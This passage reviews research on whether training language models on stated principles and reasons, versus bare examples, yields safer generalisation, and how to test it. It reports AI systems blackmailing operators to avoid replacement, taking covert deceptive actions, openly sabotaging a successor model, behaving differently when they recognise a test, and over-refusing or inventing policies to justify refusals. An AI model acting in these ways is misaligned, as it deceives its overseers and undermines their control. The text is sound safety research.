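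For another data set, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt while the model was responding and deleted them before training. The best instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. Again, none of the responses contained misbehaviour, but they now included more reasoning about the ethics of the choice. Training on these responses cut misbehaviour to about 3%. The results were similar when the researchers limited every data set to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gap. The researchers had switched off the separate chain of thought, so the reasoning was part of the visible response.

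| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Staged dilemmas, correct responses | 30M tokens | 15% |
| Staged dilemmas, responses with more ethical reasoning | 30M tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85M tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3M tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, responses not rewritten | – | 19% |

In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, which is very different from the test. In one example, a user in charge of a power grid's cybersecurity asks whether automated defences should be free to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. The model explains the considerations but won't name a threshold, because the decision belongs to people who know the grid. After training on 3M tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the staged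 dilemmas as it had after training on 85M tokens of staged dilemmas.

The model trained on advice also had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's broad automated assessment, ahead of models trained on either amount of staged dilemmas. Anthropic included such dilemmas when it trained one of its products, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on them. The two products differ in other ways too, so the experimental models are better evidence.

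### Other explanations for the improvement

The 15% and 3% results come from an experiment that compared responses with less ethical reasoning to responses with more, and other things changed at the same time. Even the plain responses included some reasons. In one that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the model refuses to sabotage a rival system because this would compromise its integrity. People often have these results in mind when they say that reasons matter more than actions, but the experiment didn't compare responses with reasons to responses without them.

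One of them was the quality of the responses. To build the advice data, a copy of Claude drafted each response under instructions based on the constitution, and a fresh copy then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Leaving out the rewriting raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%, nearly the rate before training. Leaving out a similar revision of the users' questions raised it only to 2%, which is within the margin of error. The unrewritten responses were already ethical advice from a capable model, so ethical advice alone is evidently not enough. The rewriting may have made the principles clearer or improved the advice in general. Rewriting the responses without the constitution in view would help separate these effects.

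Google DeepMind used a similar procedure to teach Gemini 3 Flash a list of good traits, and its researchers also came to regard critique and rewriting as the most important stage. They recommend that anyone on a tight budget save the best model for it.

Another complication is that the best set of instructions for generating the data told the model to oppose deception and defer to humans, which nearly describes how to pass the test. The trained model may have learned that particular disposition and not a more general ability to work out what is right. The advice data was also closer to the test than it looks. To produce it, the researchers first told a model which behaviour worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked it for relevant principles from the constitution. The conversations differed from the test in form but targeted the same failure,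 which developers can't do for a failure nobody has thought of.

Varying the training environments helps even without adding explanations. Kutasov and colleagues started with environments in which users made harmful requests in ordinary chat. They kept the requests unchanged but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were useless for the requests. Models trained with some of these altered environments improved faster on the staged dilemmas. The effect was small but significant, and it must have come from the wider range of settings, since the researchers had added no explanations.

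Training text full of good reasons can also contain surface cues. Google DeepMind wanted its model to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous, and wrote examples in which it did so. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?", because the data had no examples of when not to ask. The researchers now use a language model to search each data set for patterns that recur too often before training on it.

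### Documents that explain the examples

The experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these complications because the examples stayed exactly the same. The researchers added a stage of training on synthetic documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. The documents discuss the spec from different angles and include memos, research reports and blog posts, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*.

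In Li and colleagues' simplest test, the fine-tuning examples express preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, American things, or just cream cheese. You can't tell which from the examples, as in the café case. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another by a liking for America. They trained one small Llama model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

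The model trained on the affordability documents chose cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the one trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results held on average over four training runs. Training on the documents without the cheese examples had a weaker effect, so the models weren't simply repeating opinions they had read. The stated reason determined what they learned from the examples, much as it did for the simulated agents of Lampinen and colleagues.

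Li and colleagues then tried the method on agents that discover they may be replaced. The spec for this experiment drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence and explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why the ends may not justify the means. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without the tools or long email threads used in the test. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model without the documents, using conversations that included a chain of thought about the spec, as in the supervised stage of deliberative alignment.

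| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misbehaviour | Qwen3-32B, misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning about the spec | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on both documents and conversations worked much better than training on either alone. The comparison is a little unfair to deliberative alignment, which normally continues with reinforcement learning, and the copies without documents also trained on less text. To check whether more conversations would make up the difference, the researchers held the documents at 41M tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Adding documents helped at every size. Without them, Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times as many conversations to do as well, or about ten times as many if the conversations included reasoning.

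With enough of those reasoning conversations, though, Qwen3-32B trained without the documents nearly caught up with the version trained on them. Both versions approached zero misbehaviour, so the test could not measure any remaining difference. On this model, the documents mostly reduced the number of examples needed. It would take a harder test to find out whether they also taught something that examples couldn't.

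The spec in this experiment was again about the failure being tested. The order of training differed from that in the cheese experiment. In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a co-author explains that the agent tests started from models that had already been through instruction tuning because the team wanted to know whether the method would improve finished models.

### When documents have little effect

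Kutasov and colleagues also cut blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. The benefit survived later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But the researchers aren't sure why stories work. They had found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which suggests the model was relying on what it had learned from text about AI systems in general. Stories might change its expectations about how AI systems behave without teaching it any principle, and the researchers say any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work.

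*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, reported a negative result. OpenAI trained two copies of a model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems. The AI always chose the aligned action in one set of documents and the misaligned action in the other. A third copy was not trained on any of these documents. All three then had the same training in maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

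On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On realistic chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones mostly scored about the same, and on agent tests all three copies had similar averages. The copy trained on misaligned stories sometimes did best. The documents explained why the AI had avoided the alternative, so reasons in a story aren't enough by themselves. However, the documents didn't discuss a spec and weren't followed by examples of good behaviour. Li and colleagues also found documents alone much less effective than documents with examples.

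Later training can also erode the effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), training on documents about compassion gave a small Llama model an advantage that disappeared after instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated samples.

Google DeepMind's results were in between. Its researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash in four kinds of unfamiliar situation. Fine-tuning on chat examples helped in all four, and training on documents helped in most. One test came close to an adaptive attack: an auditor model had five turns to make Gemini violate a trait and could change its approach after each response. The documents were much better than the chat examples at teaching the model to state the traits, but early versions could state them without reliably acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues had found that knowledge and behaviour rose together, so recall may be a useful sign of progress, but a model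 can acquire it before its behaviour changes reliably.

### Explained values or more rules

Some developers prefer to give a model clear rules, while others prefer to explain the values behind the rules and rely on its judgement. Li and colleagues compared these approaches using three specs with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, another added the reasons for each rule, and the third divided each rule into many sub-rules. The researchers made the two longer specs equal in length and used the same amount of training text for all three, so this comparison is better controlled than most.

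Both additions reduced misbehaviour in the agent tests. The clearest difference was in what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with sub-rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explained values | 2% | 0% |

A bare rule leaves its purpose open to interpretation. Sub-rules close some of the loopholes, and an explanation seems to close more, at least for Qwen2.5-32B. For Qwen3-32B, the spec with sub-rules and the spec with explanations differ by only two points. Detail clearly has some value of its own, so these results don't support writing a spec with only explanations and no specific rules.

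### Training against scheming

OpenAI and Apollo Research applied deliberative alignment to o3 and o4-mini. Real scheming would involve long-term hidden goals, which these models didn't have. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) therefore measures covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The spec forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Under it, the model must also treat uncertain cases as violations, report problems to humans, and not let any rationalization override these principles.

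The training covered only a narrow kind of situation. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, describes tasks that a model can't complete without secretly breaking a rule. The right response is to decline and report the conflict. A model could learn to decline everything, so the researchers added nearly identical tasks in which it could resolve the conflict honestly, and rewarded finishing those. The 26 test evaluations covered much more, including sabotage, deliberate underperformance and cheating on coding tasks. They had over 180 environments and were built separately from the training tasks.

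Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Researchers read the chain of thought behind every suspected case and counted only those with unmistakable intent. Hobbhahn, who presented the work for Apollo Research, estimates that a looser count would roughly double all the figures, leaving the proportional drop about the same.

The effect was weaker on cases resembling real use. OpenAI has a test based on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, in which a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. Deception on this test fell by 55%, from 31.4% to 14.2%, compared with a 97% drop for o3 on the 26 evaluations. OpenAI warns that the two results were measured differently and says it doesn't fully understand the gap.

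One possible reason is that the models recognised that the tests were artificial. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that o3 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of samples before the training and 4.5% afterwards, while o4-mini went from 0.9% to 5.5%. When the researchers removed such remarks from o3's reasoning and let it continue, the model took covert actions more often. Hobbhahn thinks this awareness explains some of the improvement but very probably not all of it.

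In the remaining failures, the models sometimes never mentioned the spec, and sometimes cited the rule against lying and then lied. Very rarely, they made up a principle that permitted their behavior, as o1 had occasionally invented policies to justify a refusal. Further training in coding and similar skills, which used more than 100 times the computation of the anti-scheming training, slightly weakened the principles' effect on o4-mini. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and the share of cases in which it cited the spec fell from 81.5% to 65.8%.

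Another experiment suggests that the models could take the principles rather literally. The researchers first trained o4-mini to have a secret goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. Sabotage became much less common, especially covert sabotage. But in some cases the model reasoned that the principles ruled out only secret sabotage, so it announced that it would sabotage the successor, did so, and emailed people about it. Hobbhahn counts this as progress because the behaviour was now in the open. But one would expect the same behaviour from a model that had learned a rule about secrecy without learning the reason for it.

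OpenAI attributes much of the generalization to the spec, saying the model refers to it in new environments. This is plausible, given how often the model cited it. But OpenAI, Apollo Research and Hobbhahn all compare the trained models with the original ones, and none mentions a copy trained on the same tasks without the spec. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the principles rather than from rewarding honest behaviour.

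### Rewarding good behaviour without teaching a spec

Training with rewards can generalize widely without synthetic document training beforehand. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report an OpenAI experiment of this kind in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They listed 15 good traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. A language model combined each trait with areas such as health, law and engineering to write difficult conversations and criteria for a good response to each. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded responses that met the criteria. They compared the result with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training.

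The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers hadn't used in training, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was statistically significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three. It also did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used data from real conversations, but the average improvement across those 16 was only 3.6 points, so here too the benefit was smaller in more realistic cases.

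In the most demanding version, all the new conversations were about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. These gains came from rewarded behaviour, and few results in this area show transfer to tasks so different from the training conversations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The improvements therefore came from the change in grading criteria rather than from the conversations alone.

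The developers came closer to testing attacks by adding an instruction to adopt a persona. The table shows average scores over five health and mental-health evaluations, where higher is better.

| Added persona | Ordinary training | Training on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Gives bad medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives forbidden mental-health responses | 0.184 | about 0.423 |
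| Gives careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful personas did much less damage to the model trained on good traits than to the other model, while the helpful persona improved both about equally. The model trained on good traits had become harder to push in a bad direction without becoming harder to direct in general. However, the test used fixed prompts about health, a subject covered in training, and the model hasn't been tested against an attacker who adapts.

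Its resistance to harmful fine-tuning is less certain. Training on bad medical advice lowered its score on a general test of misalignment by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for another model. But the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so any reinforcement learning might have given similar protection.

Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. Refusing is sometimes right in the alignment evaluations, but the increase in everyday chat is a drawback. The model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only the cases in which neither model had refused, so the extra refusals don't explain the main result.

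### Whether the reasons have to be stated

The OpenAI experiment is strong evidence that a developer can get broad generalization without teaching a model a written spec. It doesn't quite show that examples work without principles, because descriptions of the traits shaped both the conversations and the grading criteria. The principles therefore influenced the model through its rewards, as in Constitutional AI. Many criteria also required something like a reason. For example, a good response about updating warehouse robots' software had to state the remaining risk plainly. If the model already had concepts of honesty and caution, it could have used them to work out what the grader rewarded, and would then have learned to apply them more consistently.

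A stated reason may help most when the examples could teach several different lessons, which would explain both this result and the cheese experiment. Preferences about cheese fit several values, so the documents could add a lot by specifying which one was meant. Difficult conversations with detailed criteria rule out more of the alternatives, so a document can add less. This would also explain why Qwen3-32B almost caught up once it had enough conversations with reasoning. Nobody has tested this directly by training models on the same rewarded conversations with and without documents about the traits.

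The most direct comparison of rules with and without reasons found little difference. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and preferring American things. The first constitution gave no reasons, and the second told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them. The third kept the preference for American things and derived the other four rules from American interests. Training included documents, examples and reinforcement learning. The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules, for instance by answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems.

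All three models learned to break the rules. Halfway through this training, they gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests rewritten as maths, compared with 82% for the original model at the same point, but by the end the rates were roughly equal. The type of reason made no consistent difference to this rate or to the results of the honesty and misalignment tests. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm showed about the same delay, so the rule's content also had little effect on it.

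Of the three models' harmful answers, 92% included reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% of the original model's. The rate was about the same for the models with value-based reasons as for the others. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that explaining values reduces policy misuse, but they didn't reward their models for misbehaving. Such rewards may undo most safety training, whatever reasons the training gives.

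Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest benefit. And they chose an odd reason for avoiding harm, that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That might make a model more likely to follow the rule, but it does little to clarify what counts as serious harm. When asked about using stolen credit cards, one model decided its rule didn't apply because nobody would be physically hurt. A reason that mentioned the victims' losses would have addressed that argument.

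## Tests for whether a model learned a principle or a surface cue

The model that excused using stolen credit cards because nobody would be physically hurt could reason fluently about its rule against harm. Testing whether such a model has learned the principle behind the rule requires many cases where the principle and its likely imitations lead to different answers.

### A definition in terms of behaviour

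A model has learned a principle, over some range of cases, if its response changes when the reason for the response changes and stays the same when only surface details change. At the café, the answer to an order for walnut cake should depend on whether the guest has a nut allergy, not on whether they call the cake "gâteau aux noix". The nut-word rule fails here too, because following it would mean serving an allergic guest who orders in French. The definition has to include the range of cases because two rules can agree on every case anyone has tried and still differ on others.

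Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the two shapes always appeared in different corners. The network did well on new images with the same pattern but no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. They recommend tests that differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined right answer and are hard for most current models. They also adapt a maxim from animal psychology, saying that researchers should never credit a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result.

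Contrast sets are one way to apply that maxim. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test cases, usually changing the right answer. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every version right. If each set pairs a harmful request with a harmless edit of it, a model that refuses everything gets half the requests right but no complete sets. The consistency score therefore penalises over-refusal as well as successful attacks.

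Adversarial examples change the input but keep the right answer the same. A test for a principle needs these as well as changes that alter the right answer. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can show that a model's rule is wrong but can't confirm that it is right, because nobody can label every nearby case. The same limit applies to each test in the table.

| Test | What a pass counts against | How a model could pass without the principle |
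|---|---|---|
| Hold out an attack family | Memorising known attacks | The families share a cue, or the model refuses anything odd |
| Edit requests in minimal pairs | Relying on alarming words | Training included similar pairs |
| Keep the examples, change the stated principle | The examples alone fixing the behaviour | The text taught a loose preference |
| Edit or add a rule after training | Using a fixed list of rules | The model obeys any rule in its prompt |
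| Shuffle the rationales or use filler | Gains from length or style alone | True rationales contain useful keywords |
| Corrupt the chain of thought | Reasoning that has no effect | A cue controls the reasoning |
| Compare recitation with application | Knowing a rule without acting on it | A cue happens to fit the tested situations |
| Probe internal activations | The model lacking the information | The information doesn't affect the answer |

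### New attacks and edited requests

A good score on attack families held out of training doesn't prove that a model learned a principle. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract a model's system prompt. The researchers trained it four times, leaving out a different attack family each time, and it caught 99.98% of the omitted attacks on average, with no false alarms. The detector learned from labelled attacks, so it may have done well simply because the four families share the features it relies on. The defence in *AttentionSwitch* also did well on kinds of attack it hadn't trained on, without any stated principle.

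A model can also score well by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems on eleven known attacks. Unsafe responses rose on average from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, but fell for three of the larger systems. Those three may be robust, or they may have misunderstood the disguised requests or refused them because they recognised a jailbreak. Testing harmless requests in the same disguises would help to separate these explanations, since a model that judges the content should still answer them.

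Minimal pairs test more directly whether a model responds to a prompt's content. XSTest includes 200 unsafe prompts worded similarly to its harmless questions (*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, 2026). *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses closer pairs, in which both prompts name the same event or institution but one asks for facts and the other for advocacy. Training on such pairs sharply reduced over-refusal, while refusals of the harmful versions stayed high. After such training, however, similar pairs are a weaker test.

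The opposite kind of pair keeps the harmful purpose fixed and changes the wording. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, wrote four versions of each of 120 high-risk requests, varying whether the request included concrete context and whether it explicitly mentioned risk. They asked 25 models to identify the purpose of each version, and separately recorded how the models responded to it as assistants.

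When a model had identified the purpose of both versions, adding context lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 points (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 30.8). The models had enough information to respond consistently but often didn't. Among pairs where they had identified every part of the purpose, the drop was only 6.4 points, so incomplete understanding may explain some of the larger drop. The labels were also noisy, because language models assigned them and their refusal labels matched the human verdict only 77% of the time.

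### Changing the principle or the rules

The cheese experiment kept the training examples fixed and changed the explanation that came before them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used the same design with models that assign crews to trading ships. One model trained on documents about a charter that allocates work by fairness rules and never mentions cost. Another trained on documents about maximising profit. Both then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter's rules and profit maximisation always led to the same choice of crew.

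When the approaches disagreed in testing, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92%. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite approach. After this change, the first model followed the charter 13% of the time and the second chose profit 46%.

This isn't clearly a failure to learn, because only the 164 examples distinguished between the approaches, so a learner had good reason to give them weight. It is still a practical problem, because a developer's data may contain a few examples that reward the wrong thing.

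Baines and colleagues also tested whether the documents could teach two of the charter's seven clauses when fine-tuning demonstrated only the other five. Training on the documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The documents included demonstrations of the two clauses, and replacing these with descriptions reduced the benefit. The principle transferred to rules absent from fine-tuning, but only partly, and some of the benefit came from examples. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition.

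A developer can also change a rule after training and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes this test on a model that checks agents' actions. After the edits, the model correctly judged the safety of all 30 actions whose status had changed, but only 24 of the 30 whose status hadn't. It wrongly kept marking six permitted cases of data retention as unsafe, which a test of only the changed actions would have missed.

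*SafePyramid* (2026) rewrites policies with invented concepts and terms, so memorised rules are less useful. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) changes the rules during a task. An agent trained only to finish the work published a report under an approval that no longer applied, while a safety-trained agent updated both the report and the approval.

Passing these tests shows that a model can use a rule it has just read. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in their reasoning models when they added a guideline at answer time. But a model that obeys every new rule will also obey one from an attacker, so the tests should include rule edits from people with no authority to make them.

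### Removing the content from rationales

Shuffling the words in rationales tests whether the reasons matter or only the additional text. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small language models on common-sense questions with rationales from a larger model, then scrambled the word order within each rationale. The table gives accuracy for one of the models, GPT-2, on one data set.

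| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 63.1% |
| Rationale before the answer | 67.2% |
| Scrambled rationale before the answer | 34.6% |
| Rationale after the answer | 70.9% |
| Scrambled rationale after the answer | 69.6% |

When the rationale came after the answer, word order hardly mattered, and a few key words were enough to produce the whole gain. A rationale can therefore improve a model by pointing to relevant words, without teaching it any argument. Meaningless filler before the answer also helped GPT-2, though never as much as real rationales.

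The drop to 34.6% is harder to interpret because that model had to write nonsense before answering, which could hurt its performance even if the argument had contributed nothing. Swapping whole rationales between cases, as Ludan and colleagues did, is a fairer control because the sentences stay readable. But a mismatched rationale may also hurt performance by teaching the model to ignore what it has written.

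### Whether the written reasoning drives the answer

A model could refuse because of a familiar phrase and still write a good explanation about harm. Researchers test for this by planting a hint, such as a suggested answer, in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

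Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, so these figures depend on the grading method. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that a model may leave out a hint because its explanation is incomplete, even though the reasoning it does give contributed to the answer.

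Changing the reasoning and measuring the effect on the answer avoids some of this ambiguity. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then five answers from each chain. Once they fixed the chain, the answers varied much less. For gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the chain almost completely determined the outcome.

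If corrupting a model's chain of thought changes its decision, the text matters, but the part that matters need not be a reason. In a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning could decide the outcome. For one request about identity theft, the model refused in all 15 samples when the opening described someone asking the question, but complied almost every time when a nearly synonymous opening described the model working the question out for itself. Corrupting this model's chain of thought would have a strong effect, even though a surface cue controlled the decision. In the prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues examined closely, gpt-oss-20b settled on an answer more gradually, as one would expect if it were weighing reasons.

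A better test therefore edits the model's reasoning in two ways. The first edit changes the wording but keeps the argument, so the answer should stay the same. The second reverses a relevant fact, such as whether the user has permission, so the answer should change. This test works best on disguised requests, because *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that the influence of written reasoning depends on how hard the task is. A model may refuse an obviously harmful request whatever its reasoning contains.

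Training can also weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites results in which rewarding only correct answers cut faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Safety training that rewards refusals and ignores the quality of the reasons given for them could have the same effect.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

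Baines and colleagues compared two charter-trained models that discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often, but one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%. Asking the models about the charter would not have revealed this difference. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured how often open-weight models correctly identified a harm but still gave harmful guidance. The rate was 4% for trafficking and 79% for surveillance, so a model applying a principle in one area is weak evidence that it will apply it in another.

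The size of the gap between knowledge and action can mislead. *GrandGuard* (2026), a benchmark of risks to older users, subtracts the share of safe responses from the share of prompts a model recognises as unsafe. GPT-4.1-Mini had a negative gap, which looks good, but only because it did badly on both measures.

Researchers use probes to look for knowledge inside a model. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), the model contained most of the information about which medical cases were dangerous but didn't use it. A linear probe trained on medical cases ranked a dangerous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, while the model's answers flagged only 45.1% of the dangerous cases.

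A probe can also learn a surface cue, such as the topic of a request. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reduces this risk by matching prompts on topic and structure. Researchers have to change a signal to find out whether it affects behaviour. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed an internal direction associated with refusal, and compliance with harmful requests rose in all four of their models. The models also became worse at ordinary reasoning tasks, typically by 5% to 30%, so the direction wasn't specific to refusal or to a principle about harm.

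### Unsafe behaviour left over from the base model

A model can also apply a principle on one attempt and not on the next. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (April 2026), Pathmanathan and Huang trained six models on safety reasoning written by seven reasoning models, then sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For many requests that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try, more than half of the responses were safe.

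When the trained model gave unsafe responses, its internal activations also stayed closer to those of the same model before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose, from the eight responses, the one whose activations were least like the original model's. Averaged over the models, this reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on three collections of attacks, and by 22% to 48% when the models had also had reinforcement learning. This selection had almost no effect on models with ordinary instruction tuning.

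They conclude that unsafe habits from the base model survive alongside the new reasoning. Their evidence fits this, but it only shows a correlation with similarity to the original model. Refusals may differ most from the original model's usual answers, and if so, the method partly selects for refusing. Accuracy fell by about 8% on maths and 11% on general knowledge, and neither measure would detect over-refusal.

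They also ran a small adaptive test with PAIR. Training on reasoning cut PAIR's success rate from 88% to 68% on a one-billion-parameter Llama model and from 68% to 18% on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Selecting among responses then made almost no difference (66% and 18%). They compared these results only with the models before this training, so the test doesn't show whether training on the same number of bare refusals would have worked as well. The study also gives a good reason to sample each request several times in any such test, since one safe answer may be luck.

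### When a model recognises a test

A model's good behaviour in a test may depend on cues that the situation is artificial, as the anti-scheming results suggested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may also behave badly in a simulation because its actions there have no consequences.

Researchers measure this awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested, or by asking it to tell tests from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses both measures and notes that some tasks may always look like tests, because nobody yet gives models such high-stakes work. Neither measure shows whether the awareness changed the model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which a reasoning model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its behaviour. But it also describes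 an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has accidentally overfitted to features of tests from one that uses those features strategically, and argues that the two look the same within the test. In either case, the model would have failed to learn the principle, because its response would depend on features of the test rather than on the reason for responding that way.

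A model that becomes careful when a prompt looks like a test is probably less of a problem for jailbreak tests than for staged dilemmas, because real jailbreaks often look just as strange as test ones and would prompt the same care. The greater danger is that the model will miss a harmful request that looks like everyday use. Developers could check for this by building minimal pairs from real conversations, changing only the detail that makes the request harmful.

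### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The comparisons so far omit at least one important control. A decisive experiment would train copies of one base model in four ways, using the same attacks, harmless requests and final answers each time. One teacher model would write all the rationales.

| Arm | Documents | Text before each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Examples alone | Unrelated | Words copied from the request |
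| Shuffled rationales | Unrelated | Reasons from another case with the same answer |
| True rationales | Unrelated | Reasons for this case |
| Principle documents | Explain the principles | Words copied from the request |

All four arms would have the same number of training tokens, and all the models would write the same amount before answering. The researchers would adjust the share of harmless requests in training until every arm refused, say, 5% of a separate harmless set that included requests in odd formats. Otherwise, the most cautious model would score best just by refusing more requests.

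Researchers would then leave out each attack family in turn, retrain all four arms and test them on the omitted family. Starting from several base models would guard against results that depend on one pretraining seed. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the attack success rates that different hypotheses predict on held-out families.

| Hypothesis | Examples alone | Shuffled rationales | True rationales | Principle documents |
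|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the examples matter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Any text that looks like reasoning helps | 20% | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Reasons help only when tied to cases | 20% | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| Principles help however they are taught | 20% | 20% | 15% | 15% |

If training on examples with shuffled rationales gave worse results than training on examples alone, the mismatched reasons would be harmful, and the gap between true and shuffled rationales would overstate the value of the true ones.

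Finally, a fresh adaptive attacker would get the same number of attempts against each model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the attacker succeeds 60% of the time against the model trained on examples alone. A 45% success rate against the model trained with true rationales would suggest that the rationales still protect it when the attacker adapts. A rate near 60% would suggest that the model learned either a broader cue, which the attacker found, or a principle that it applies unreliably. Running minimal pairs on the successful attacks could help to tell these apart.

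### How many attacks the experiment needs

Telling a 20% success rate from a 15% one takes more attempts than many of the existing comparisons used. For two arms with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent attempts needed in each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a rate of 0.20 from a rate of 0.15 takes about 900 attempts per arm, calculated as (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. This sample size covers a single comparison chosen in advance, such as true rationales against shuffled ones.

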